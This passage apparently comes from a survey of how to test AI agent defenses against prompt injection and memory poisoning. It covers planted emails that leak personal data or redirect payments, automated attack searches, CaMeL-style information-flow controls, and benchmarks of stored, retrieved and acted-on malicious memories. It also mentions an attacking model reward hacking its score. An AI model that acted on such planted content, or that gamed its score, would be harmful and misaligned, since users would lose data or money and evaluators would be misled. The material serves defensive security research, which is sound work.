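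The target could also benefit from history. In another test with three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles when the target started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 when the target remembered earlier rounds. Another defense added a paragraph telling the target to prefer its main task over later text that contradicted it. This reduced the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26% across six scenarios, and to zero in two that involved forged authority, but made no difference in the scenario about protecting a password.

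Adapting an attack doesn't always work better than repeating it, though. In a jailbreak experiment for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model with ten turns to learn from its failures did worse than ten independent repetitions of its first turn would have. If a test reports only an adaptive attack's final success rate, readers can't tell whether adapting worked better than repetition would have.

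Revised attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones against more recent models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents with fixed injections, which succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts and could revise the injection between them, the rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Success rates were lower for attacks that had to change something rather than only alter the agent's answer, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

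### Judges that attackers can fool

An automated attack needs a score to optimize, and that score can be misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model had to make a defended model output a target phrase, and it could choose the phrase. It learned to repeat the same string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This behavior, which researchers call reward hacking, raised the score without revealing anything about the defense.

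Many studies use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded. These judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so an attack may fool the judge without achieving anything else. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

AgentDojo avoids the problem by using short programs that check whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Hofer and colleagues used these programs to count successes. During the search, they also had a language model score each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no gives the search little direction, but these scores did not affect the reported results.

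Programs also make mistakes. Jain and colleagues note that theirs can miss a password that the model repeats while refusing to reveal it. Some outcomes also need interpretation, such as whether an email gives a misleading account of a dispute. For these, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, used a program to extract the relevant text and a model to answer one yes-or-no question about it. People who checked a sample of the automatic scores, including some from programs alone, agreed with them 97% of the time.

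### Training Gemini on attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. The researchers developed each attack once against the undefended model and once with the defense in place. The second, adaptive version did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. It did worse in the other eight, and the researchers suspect that those defenses gave the attack's search a poor signal, as obfuscated gradients do for images.

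Shi and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But a new attack developed against Gemini 2.5 leaked a passport number through a calendar entry 94.6% of the time. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test.

The training had some effect. When the same kind of attack used email instead of the calendar, its success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning after the untrusted content, telling the model not to reveal private information, helped more. With the warning, the calendar attack's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5.

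The warning can also stop the model from sharing information that the user wants it to share, and Shi and colleagues think it may be overfitted to their simple scenarios. It would not protect the print shop, where the attacker wants to redirect a payment rather than obtain a secret.

### Restricting what untrusted data can cause

The defenses described so far all depend on a model to recognize or resist malicious text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead restricts what untrusted data can cause. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

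When the program needs information from an email, a second model reads the email and returns a value. This model is quarantined, meaning it cannot change the program's sequence of steps. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy and allows or denies the call.

If the office manager asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the program might find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and send the money. A malicious email can't add a step that forwards her inbox to a stranger, but it can still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore needs a policy that blocks payments to any account number from an outside email, even a genuine one.

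Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL. Most of their scenarios required the agent to take an extra action. CaMeL prevents this by fixing the agent's plan in advance, so those attacks would have been certain to fail. The team suggests testing such designs on tasks where the agent has to read the content before it can decide what to do.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most of the evidence for designs of this kind comes from static attacks. In its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful injections, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

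Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack's lower success rate suggests that it was weak. It used a single handwritten template against a small model, and the researchers say the result does not establish that Progent is robust.

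Ma and colleagues included CaMeL and Progent among the ten defenses they attacked. CaMeL was the most effective overall but also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. In their main tests, attacks on Progent succeeded no more than 11% of the time, even on the loosely worded tasks that made agents protected by filters much easier to attack.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result for Progent in November 2026. In their attacks, the planted content misstates something the task depends on, such as the size of a refund, and the agent then takes the expected action with the wrong details. Progent's rules mostly allowed these calls, so attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without a defense. Another defense, DRIFT, uses a model to remove suspicious content. With this component, attacks that stated a goal succeeded only 2.4% of the time,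 but attacks that misstated the current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. The false account number in the print shop is a similar attack.

CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to 1.3% in this test, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defense. Because the agents completed so few tasks, the low attack success rate is weak evidence that CaMeL can protect a useful agent.

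The loss of utility might be smaller with other policies and tasks, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies themselves and their tasks often require the agent to take important details from outside content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's utility loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

### What a beaten filter can still do

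A filter that fails against these attacks may still be useful if few attackers will go to this much trouble. Nasr and colleagues see some value in filters because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Simple attacks do circulate, such as the promotional prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A filter can also slow down a more capable attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attack searches took a median of 13 queries without a defense and 46 with PIGuard.

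PIGuard stopped static attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of these tasks, but static attacks succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 30% without it. The extra queries may not deter attackers, since Shi and colleagues estimate that developing a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

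Blocking most attempts is also less useful if the attacker can keep trying, and one successful write may be enough to compromise an agent with memory. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

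## What must the threat model of a memory defense state?

The success rate of attacks on a memory defense means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and observes, and what resources they have. A 2% success rate could describe an expert with a copy of the defense and a month to practice, or a stranger who sent one email. For memory defenses, the threat model must also state the delay between a memory write and its effect, and which parts of the system the defense relies on.

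### What the attacker wants

In the print shop example, the attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action, such as paying the wrong account. Other attackers want data. In the attack that Piet and colleagues study, a planted email does nothing until the user brings up a sensitive topic such as taxes or health. The assistant then emails the details to the attacker.

The attacker in *Utility Under Attack* wants the agent to retrieve a false statement and rely on it in later sessions. One planted memory, for example, misstates how many music playlists the user has and contains no instruction. The memory system in this study screens all content before storing it, and the screening caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard collection but none of the 360 false statements. The defense therefore looks fairly good under a threat model limited to instructions, but useless under one that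 includes false statements.

A defense can also leave out a goal on purpose. The gate in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* covers consequential actions such as payments, changed settings and outgoing data, but not what the agent tells its user. If the office manager asked which paper supplier was cheapest, a planted claim could shape the answer even if the gate worked as designed.

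An attacker may want to make the memory useless, and some defenses make this easier. The system in *Utility Under Attack* can apply a penalty that ranks memories from outside channels below internal ones. When the penalty was large enough, the system never retrieved genuine information from outside. Anyone who could route a genuine source through an untrusted channel could therefore hide it from the agent.

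### How the attacker gets in

The threat model must state how the attacker writes to memory, because "the attacker can write to memory" could describe a database administrator, a customer or a stranger with an email account. AgentPoison, the attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), places records directly in the store, so a filter that checks content on its way into memory would stop none of them, however accurate it was.

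MINJA depends on a shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account, which Dong and colleagues consider far more feasible than directly accessing the memory store. Separate memories would not protect the print shop, because the false account number arrives in the manager's own inbox.

"Content from outside" is still too vague. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which such content gets into memory. For each channel, the table gives the share of trials that ended with malicious content in memory, or a range where they tested two kinds of attack.

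| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the text | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | a command to remember something | the command itself | 18–68% | 43–76% |
| Standing policy | content that seems to fit a saving rule in the system prompt | the model's judgment | 8–32% | 65–73% |
| Compaction | a full context window or the end of a session | the model's summary of the session | 45% | 85% |
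| Experience to procedure | a finished task that looks reusable | the model's judgment | no such channel | 58% |

The email to the print shop could use any of the four. It could tell the assistant to save the new account number, or state the number and rely on a vague rule about saving useful information. It could repeat the number so often that the session summary includes it. If the agent writes its own procedures, the number could end up in a saved routine for paying suppliers.

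Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine structural vulnerabilities. Two are in the model. It can't reliably tell instructions from data, which opens the explicit channel, and it loses track of where a statement came from, which affects the policy and compaction channels. Two more are in the prompts, which have vague rules about what to save and summarizing instructions that don't separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

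The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. Text from every source shares one context, and nothing checks a memory between the model's decision and storage. These two weaknesses affect every channel except the last. Outsiders can also trigger compaction by supplying long content. Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it. An agent that refines its procedures through use also treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so it may build later versions around a malicious step.

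A defense that ignores commands in emails would address the explicit channel and leave the other three open. If its developers had tested only commands, they could truthfully report that it stops attackers who "write to memory". Attackers also need different knowledge for different channels. To use explicit instructions, they only have to know that the agent responds to plain language. To use compaction, they have to estimate how much text triggers a summary. In HERMES, the threshold is 2,200 characters, less than a page.

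### Knowledge, feedback and attempts

A threat model should state separately whether the attacker knows the system prompt, the memory design, the model's weights (the parameters that determine its behavior), the defense, and the model that searches the memory, because an attacker may know some of these but not others. Chen and colleagues give their attacker full access to the search model, so that the attacker can craft a trigger phrase that reliably retrieves the planted records. Keeping the search model secret may not help much, since phrases crafted for one search model also worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. However, the attack requires the phrase to appear in the user's own request, and the print shop's manager would have little reason to type it.

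The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the user. *Utility Under Attack* assumes an attacker who knows what questions the agent is likely to get. But in its experiment, the model that wrote the false statements received each exact question and its correct answer, which is more than most outsiders would know.

Feedback is what the attacker can observe after an attempt. Dong and colleagues' attacker reads the agent's answer to every query. Piet and colleagues' attacker learns nothing from the live system unless the stolen data arrives, so it can't tell a blocked email from one the assistant never read. But this attacker can practice on a copy of the agent, where an automated search runs each draft of the email and a second model explains why a draft failed and suggests improvements.

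The threat model therefore needs two budgets, one for practice and one for attempts on the real target. Fifteen emails about a change of bank might make the print shop's manager suspicious, but she would not notice ten thousand practice runs on someone else's computer. Dong and colleagues send 10 or 15 attack queries per target. *Utility Under Attack* uses three false memories per question, written without revision.

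### How long the attack has to wait

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues propose a defense that lowers a memory's trust score as it ages and eventually stops retrieving it. This could work against an email attack that has to wait five weeks for an invoice. Dong and colleagues point out that it offers little protection against an attacker who uses the agent directly, because they can plant the record just before the victim's query.

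A long delay can also make an attack fail when there is no defense, for instance because the agent keeps only recent conversation and drops the planted text. Testers who trigger the attack immediately after planting it will miss both effects. Piet and colleagues ran up to 100 ordinary sessions between planting the attack and triggering it, and without a defense it still often worked.

### Knowing the rules and holding the keys

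*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a defense that signs every memory cryptographically and records which earlier memories it came from. In its threat model, the attacker knows the whole design, including the rules for blocking an action, but doesn't have the private keys and so can't forge a signature.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* makes the same distinction. Its best-informed attacker knows how the gate works and can write on a web page that a bank has confirmed a payment, but can't change the label that records the text as coming from a web page or give the user's approval.

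A threat model should list these powers individually, because real attackers sometimes gain one of them. They may steal the manager's password or break into the supplier's email account, or a trusted tool may pass on their text. Ouyang and Hou class some tools as only semi-trusted because a signature can prove that an answer came from the tool, but not that the tool got its information from an honest source. The gate in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* can accept outside information that two independent trusted sources confirm. Attack success rose from 0% to 67% when the attacker controlled two such sources instead of one.

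Ouyang and Hou's tests of a simpler defense show how much one assumption can matter. This defense checks only that each memory has a valid signature from a registered writer. It stopped every attack when the attacker planted records under an unregistered key, but none when the attacker's content arrived by a route the agent accepted and the agent saved it under its own key. The two tests differed only in who signed the planted record.

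These simulations followed a fixed script, so they show which attacks the rule covers, not how often those attacks would succeed against a real agent. Ouyang and Hou assume an attacker who knows how the defense is designed but doesn't learn from its responses. They leave to later work an attacker who probes the running system to estimate the gate's decision boundary.

### Six published attackers

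The table sets out what six studies assume. The last column lists what the attacker can't touch, which the user of the defense has to protect by other means.

| Study | Goal | Way in | Knowledge | Feedback and attempts | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues | a chosen action when a trigger phrase appears | records placed directly in the store | the search model's parameters | optimizes the phrase in advance | all but a small share of the store |
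| MINJA, Dong and colleagues | an answer about the wrong patient, drug or product | ordinary queries to an agent with shared memory | what any user can see | reads the agent's answers; 10 or 15 attack queries per target | the store itself and other users' queries |
| Trojan Hippo, Piet and colleagues | leaked personal data | outside content, such as an email | system prompt, memory design and tools, but not model weights | practices on a copy; on the target, sees only stolen data that arrives | the store, the user's queries and email account |
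| MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou | an unauthorized sensitive action | outside content, tools or other agents, through normal writes | the whole defense | fixed sequences in the main tests; no probing | private keys, host software and model weights |
| *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* | a consequential action, such as a payment | outside content that the agent may store | the defense, in the best-informed version | blatant, disguised and informed versions of each attack | origin labels and the user's approval |
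| *Utility Under Attack* | a false belief | outside content through an untrusted channel | likely questions | one pass, with no optimization | trust labels, existing memories and ranking settings |

The rows are not ordered by attacker strength. AgentPoison's attacker has the most direct access but depends on a phrase in the user's request. The attacker in the last row has no special access and does no optimization, yet gets past a filter that catches most hidden instructions. A low success rate for one of these attackers is therefore poor evidence of how well a defense stops the others.

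### How realistic should the attacker be?

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers a defense is likely to meet. Dong and colleagues doubt that attackers can often reach the store directly. Piet and colleagues consider both direct access and malicious users less realistic than outside content. Chen and colleagues defend direct access by pointing to memories hosted by other companies and to knowledge bases drawn from pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They can all be right, because deployments differ. The print shop's assistant has one trusted user, but a hospital's staff might share an agent and its memory, so a single dishonest employee could carry out an attack.

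Researchers also disagree about how much the attacker should know. Piet and colleagues describe their well-informed attacker as an upper bound, because a defense that holds against someone with full information should also hold against someone with less. This is a good reason to assume a well-informed attacker, but it doesn't make the measured success rate an upper bound because, as with the image defenses, a better search might find attacks that theirs missed.

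Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, however, argue that laboratory conditions can exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, and that MINJA was tested mostly under idealized conditions. In their health-records experiment, the attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data in answer to a question about another. The six legitimate records nearly stopped the attack on GPT-4o-mini and cut its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 53% to zero.

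The attack seems to have weakened for different reasons on the two models. On GPT-4o-mini, the injection success rate fell from 100% to 27%, which the researchers attribute to legitimate records crowding out the malicious ones in the memory search. On Llama, injection still succeeded almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples in its memory.

Doubling the number of malicious prompts from two to four made no significant difference. The search ranked memories by how few characters had to change to turn them into the new question, and the malicious records contained an extra patient number that made them a worse match. Retrieving ten memories per question instead of three raised the attacker's success rate from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27% on Llama.

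Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack, a claim that goes well beyond their experiment with six records and one pair of patients. Dong and colleagues had already tested fuller memories, with mixed results. As the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of health records and from 96% to 89% on another, and stayed at about 98% on a shopping task.

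The difference may come from what the legitimate records were about. Two of the six in the later experiment concerned the targeted patient, so they competed with the planted ones. Dong and colleagues' ordinary queries had nothing to do with the target, and their attacker also sent more malicious queries. If the subject of the records does explain the difference, the size of the memory matters less than how many genuine records it holds on the subject of the attack. For example, the print shop's assistant might have a hundred memories about customers and only one about the supplier's bank account.

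Even genuine records on the same subject may not protect an agent from false ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, each question had a history of about 250 rounds of conversation that included the correct answer. Adding three false memories per question, worded to resemble the question, cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attacker's exact knowledge of the questions probably contributed to the drop.

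The two sides are partly arguing about different parts of the threat model. Piet and colleagues' upper bound concerns what the attacker knows, while Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues focus mainly on what else is in the memory, which an outside attacker doesn't control. A tester can assume full knowledge of the defense and still fill the memory with realistic records. To make the result interpretable, the tester would need to report how many of those records concern the target and how many memories the agent retrieves at a time.

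Artificial conditions can favor the defender too. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the malicious text in a block labeled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent that reads its own email may not get such a warning.

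## How is a memory defense tested against an adapting attacker?

A threat model limits the attacker, and testers then have to find the best attack within those limits. Searching by hand is slow for agent memory, because a single email has to get into memory, be retrieved at the right moment and change what the agent does. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the *Trojan Hippo* study, automated the search.

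The target is a simulated email assistant that reads one malicious email and then goes through up to 100 harmless sessions. After that, the user brings up one of five sensitive topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity. The attack succeeds only if the assistant emails the attacker all the personal details in the user's message. The researchers tested the four memory designs described earlier: the full conversation history, chunk search, the list of notes and Mem0.

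### How the search works

The search starts with a varied set of candidate emails. In each round, a language model writes eight new versions of selected candidates. The assistant runs on each version in a fresh copy of the environment, and software checks whether the data reached the attacker. Another language model scores the attempt from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. Better emails replace weaker ones, but the program keeps a mix of lengths and styles so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. The search ends when an email gets a perfect score or after 40 rounds, which is at most 320 new emails.

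Das and colleagues ran a separate search for each combination of topic, memory design and defense, because an email that gets past one defense may fail against another. Similarly, *APEX* (2026), a study of a defense that acts when an agent is about to use a tool, develops each attack against one defense, freezes the attack, and uses it to measure only that defense. Defenses in the same table have therefore faced different attacks. This makes the comparison fairer for someone choosing between them, since a shared set of attacks would favor whichever defense the attacks were not written for.

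An attacker who practices on a single case can produce an email that works only on that case, such as one where the user mentions a particular bank. Das and colleagues therefore develop each attack on one case and compute its final score on four held-out cases with different sentence templates, names and amounts. In the print shop, a tester would develop the false email against one invented request to pay the supplier and score it on requests worded differently.

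Yang and colleagues separate practice from scoring more strictly in MemoryDojo. They search for attacks in a synthetic environment with its own tasks and tools, and they discard attacks that name a practice tool. Scoring on held-out cases keeps testers from overstating how well an attack works, but it can also lead them to understate it, because a real attacker can practice on more than one case.

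Studies differ in how much the attacker learns from each attempt and how many attempts it gets. *PIPES* (2026) tests a defense based partly on provenance. Its attacker sees the agent's reasoning, the agent's proposed tool calls, and the defense's reasoning and verdicts, but gets at most ten attempts. The adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) knows the defense's prompts and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds. Das and colleagues allow far more attempts. It is hard to say which of these attackers is strongest, so a low attack success rate should be reported with both the number of attempts and the feedback the attacker received.

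### Security results

The table gives the attack success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions.

| Defense | What it does | List of notes | Mem0 | Chunk search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Length limit | cuts each stored item to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| User messages only | saves what the user types and nothing else | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
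| No untrusted writes | saves nothing more in a session once the assistant has read email | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Information-flow policy | blocks sending email in any session that has touched untrusted content | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 80-character limit was the weakest defense. It is meant to separate the attack's trigger condition from its instruction, so that a memory search finds only one of them. The limit is less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails the researchers had sampled, so a static test with those emails might well have made it look effective. But the attacker's search could also produce shorter emails, and with the list of notes, the limit made no difference to the success rate.

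The two restrictions on writing to memory brought the rate down to between 0% and 10%. In principle it should be zero, because neither restriction lets the text of an outside email into memory. But a control with no memory and no defense still leaked the user's details in 5% of trials, perhaps because the assistant came across the malicious email again in its inbox. The same thing may explain the leaks that remained under the two restrictions. A control without memory can be used to measure how much of an attack's success does not depend on memory.

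The information-flow policy labels sessions and memories as tainted. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. During a tainted session, the software labels everything saved as tainted and blocks all outgoing email. The planted memory has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it, and retrieving it blocks the email that the attacker needs.

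Das and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how the model behaves, so the search adds little beyond checking that the software applies the rules. The proof assumes that labels are never lost, so it does not cover an agent that copies tainted content into a memory labeled as clean. It also covers only the tools that the policy lists, so in the print shop, someone would have to add payments to that list.

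The attack's success rate against the undefended assistant varied more with GPT-5-mini, from 15% with the list of notes to 85% with Mem0. Every defense reduced it to zero except the length limit, which left it at 15% with chunk search.

### What two averages reveal about utility

Das and colleagues also measured utility, meaning how well the assistant does its legitimate tasks with the defense switched on. They used seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact the user mentioned, recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestion, and answering an email with information from memory. They then combined the seven success rates in two ways. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The harmonic mean is

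harmonic mean = 7 ÷ (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

where u₁ to u₇ are the success rates on the seven kinds of task. A low rate makes its fraction large, which pulls the result down. If any rate is zero, the harmonic mean is zero too.

When Gemini used chunk search and the memory saved only the user's messages, the assistant recalled its own suggestions 25% of the time and did the other six kinds of task perfectly. The arithmetic mean was 89% and the harmonic mean 70%. When the memory instead saved nothing after the assistant had read email, five kinds of task worked at least 95% of the time and two always failed. The arithmetic mean was 71%, which could also describe an assistant that is somewhat unreliable at everything. The harmonic mean was zero, which is only possible if at least one kind of task failed every time.

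The averages do not show which tasks a defense breaks. With chunk search, the information-flow policy had the same averages as allowing no untrusted writes, 71% and zero, but it broke different tasks. With no untrusted writes, the assistant could not remember anything from a session in which it had read email. With the information-flow policy, it could remember these sessions but could not answer an email after reading the inbox, even when the user dictated the reply. The office manager of the print shop might accept one of these losses and not the other, so she would need all seven rates.

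A harmonic mean of zero can also occur without a defense. When Gemini had the full conversation history and no defense, its arithmetic mean was 86% but its harmonic mean was zero. It could not recall facts from about a million tokens earlier (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) because the history no longer fitted in the context window. Readers can tell whether the defense caused a zero only if the undefended scores are reported beside the defended ones.

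Gemini's utility score under the information-flow policy looks doubtful on a task that involves reading the inbox and then sending a reply. The policy should block that reply, yet Gemini scored 100% with three of the four memory designs and matched its undefended score with the fourth. The policy may therefore reduce utility more than the averages suggest.

There are no public data on how often people ask an email assistant for each kind of task, so Das and colleagues also weighted the seven rates for three imagined users. Chunk search was the best memory design for all three. It worked best with no untrusted writes for a user who mostly wants the assistant to recall things, but saving only the user's messages was better for the two users who relied more on email.

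### Failed attacks and weak attackers

A low success rate can mean that the defense is strong or that the attacker's search went badly. The rates for single topics show several signs of bad luck or poor searching. For example, with Mem0 and no defense, attacks on Gemini succeeded every time on four of the topics but never on identity. With the length limit on, they succeeded on identity half the time. Shorter memories are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the undefended search probably produced a poor email for that topic. The same warning sign exposed weak attacks on image classifiers, where an attack did better with less freedom.

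Similarly, the undefended attack success rate of 15% for GPT-5-mini with the list of notes is an average of 75% on tax and 0% on the other four topics. The model may treat tax differently, but it seems more likely that the search for an attack email succeeded on tax and failed on the other four. If so, the 15% depends on those failed searches and is not a reliable measure of how safe the list of notes is.

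The samples are also small. Das and colleagues describe each overall rate as an average of 60 runs, from four cases, three repetitions and five topics. But the rates for single topics are all multiples of 25%, as if each came from four results rather than 12, so chance could account for part of these differences.

The order of the harmless sessions can strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Das and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions between planting and trigger and repeated the undefended attack 20 times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with chunk search, which is close to the largest possible for a rate between 0% and 100%, and 33 points with the full history. With the full history, 14 of the 20 runs reached 100% and the rest were much lower. Even an average over three chunk-search runs would have a standard error of about 25 points. A team that tests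 a defense with one fixed sequence of sessions may therefore be measuring the effect of that sequence rather than the effect of the defense. It would do better to compare defended and undefended agents over many different orders.

Some combinations of defense and memory should not be tested, and the dashes in the table mark two that Das and colleagues left undefined. The length limit cannot be applied to the full history, which has no separate items to shorten. The other defense, saving only the user's messages, could not be reliably enforced on the list of notes, because the assistant decides what to write there and a malicious email could persuade it to save the attacker's text. Entering 0% for these pairs would have implied that the defenses stopped attacks that were never run.

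### Attacks borrowed from another model

Cost limited which models Das and colleagues could attack in full. A full attack runs one search per topic, with five topics for each of four undefended memory designs and 14 valid pairs of design and defense. That makes 90 searches per model, or up to 28,800 new emails. They ran the full attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. For the more expensive GPT-5, they reused the emails developed against GPT-5-mini with no defense in place.

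| Model and attack | List of notes | Mem0 | Chunk search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, attacks developed against it | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5, same attacks reused | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% |

The 70% shows that GPT-5 with chunk search is vulnerable even to emails written for another model. The 0% for Mem0 is much weaker evidence. Das and colleagues think that attacks on Mem0 need more precise formatting and that a search against GPT-5 itself would probably raise the rates. A transferred attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, so a result of 0% leaves the actual risk almost entirely unknown.

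*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks developed on the attacker's own copies of a memory system, without accounting for any defense. Agents used the planted memories 67% to 73% of the time when undefended and 41% to 66% of the time with various defenses in place. Because the attacks often succeeded despite the defenses, they are good evidence against them.

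How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports results from replaying 2,679 public-contest attacks against other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the more resistant models, worked 12% to 69% of the time on other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked on most other models but only 1% to 5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimized with full access to open models did not transfer to frontier models at all, and they attribute this more to differences between model families than to size. A tester who lacks the resources to attack the target directly should therefore borrow attacks from a resistant model, and should report the results separately from adaptive attack results, as the web-agent benchmark does.

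### Stored, retrieved and acted on

*Trojan Hippo Bench* counts only whether the data reached the attacker. If the rate is 0%, the malicious text may never have entered memory, it may have been stored but never retrieved, or the model may have read it and not acted on it. In the last two cases, the print shop's assistant still has the false account number in memory, and a differently worded request or a new model could lead the assistant to use it.

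Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to measure these steps separately. It has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Malicious text appears once, in a tool's output. A language model then checks whether any recognizable form of it is in memory and whether any is in what the agent later retrieves. The table shows results for five memory systems, each running GPT-5.6 Luna, on sequences that stay within one domain. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for an unoptimized attack, and the figure after it is for an attack that a search adapted to that memory system.

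| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in a later session | Acted on, if retrieved | Succeeded in at least one later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98% | 90 → 93% | 23 → 47% | 46 → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100% | 33 → 31% | 23 → 30% | 25 → 30% |
| Letta | 99 → 96% | 65 → 72% | 24 → 64% | 17 → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77% | 57 → 72% | 14 → 29% | 15 → 40% |
| Memora | 98 → 99% | 86 → 93% | 24 → 32% | 39 → 67% |

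Unoptimized attacks had the lowest per-task success rates with Graphiti and Mem0, about 8% of later tasks each, but for different reasons. Mem0 often failed to store the malicious text, probably because it reduces each session to short facts. Graphiti nearly always stored the text but seldom retrieved it. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but the facts it returned to the agent did not include it.

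The columns also show where adapting the attack helped. With Letta, it changed storage and retrieval little but made the agent far more likely to act on what it retrieved. A test that only checked whether the text reached memory would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

Malicious text can also spread to new memory entries, because an agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of doing so. With the optimized attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved at least one entry written or altered after the original session. A defense that deletes the first entry may leave later ones, so a test has to check for those too.

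Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. The attack's success rate against Letta fell to zero, while against Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. But the search for attacks had only used agents whose memory started empty, so the result for Letta does not show what an attacker could do after practicing on a filled memory. MemoryDojo does not include any defenses, and Yang and colleagues list adding them as future work.

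*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows an attack from the first write to memory through the harm it causes and the clean-up. Its 310 cases run on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the agent wrote to memory in 91% of cases, and the malicious content was still there afterward in 84%. The agent recalled the content in 76% and adopted it as a basis for action in 54%, and the full attack caused the intended harm in 50%. The biggest drop comes between recalling the content and adopting it, so the model's own judgment stopped more attacks than the memory systems did.

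Separate rates can mislead readers who see only one of them. On the Hermes agent with the MiniMax-M3 model, the full attack succeeded 49% of the time with Mem0 and 35% with the built-in memory. Mem0 stored the malicious content in 87% of cases, compared with 59% for the built-in memory. Stored malicious content then led to harm 56% of the time with Mem0 and 59% with the built-in memory, so a reader who saw only this last rate would think Mem0 was slightly safer.

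To test clean-up, Chen, Xie and colleagues start again from a copy of the poisoned memory and ask the agent to check it for security problems. Agents removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86% of the poisoned cases, but they did this and kept all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 56%. If the test counted only removals, an agent that deleted every memory would get a perfect score.

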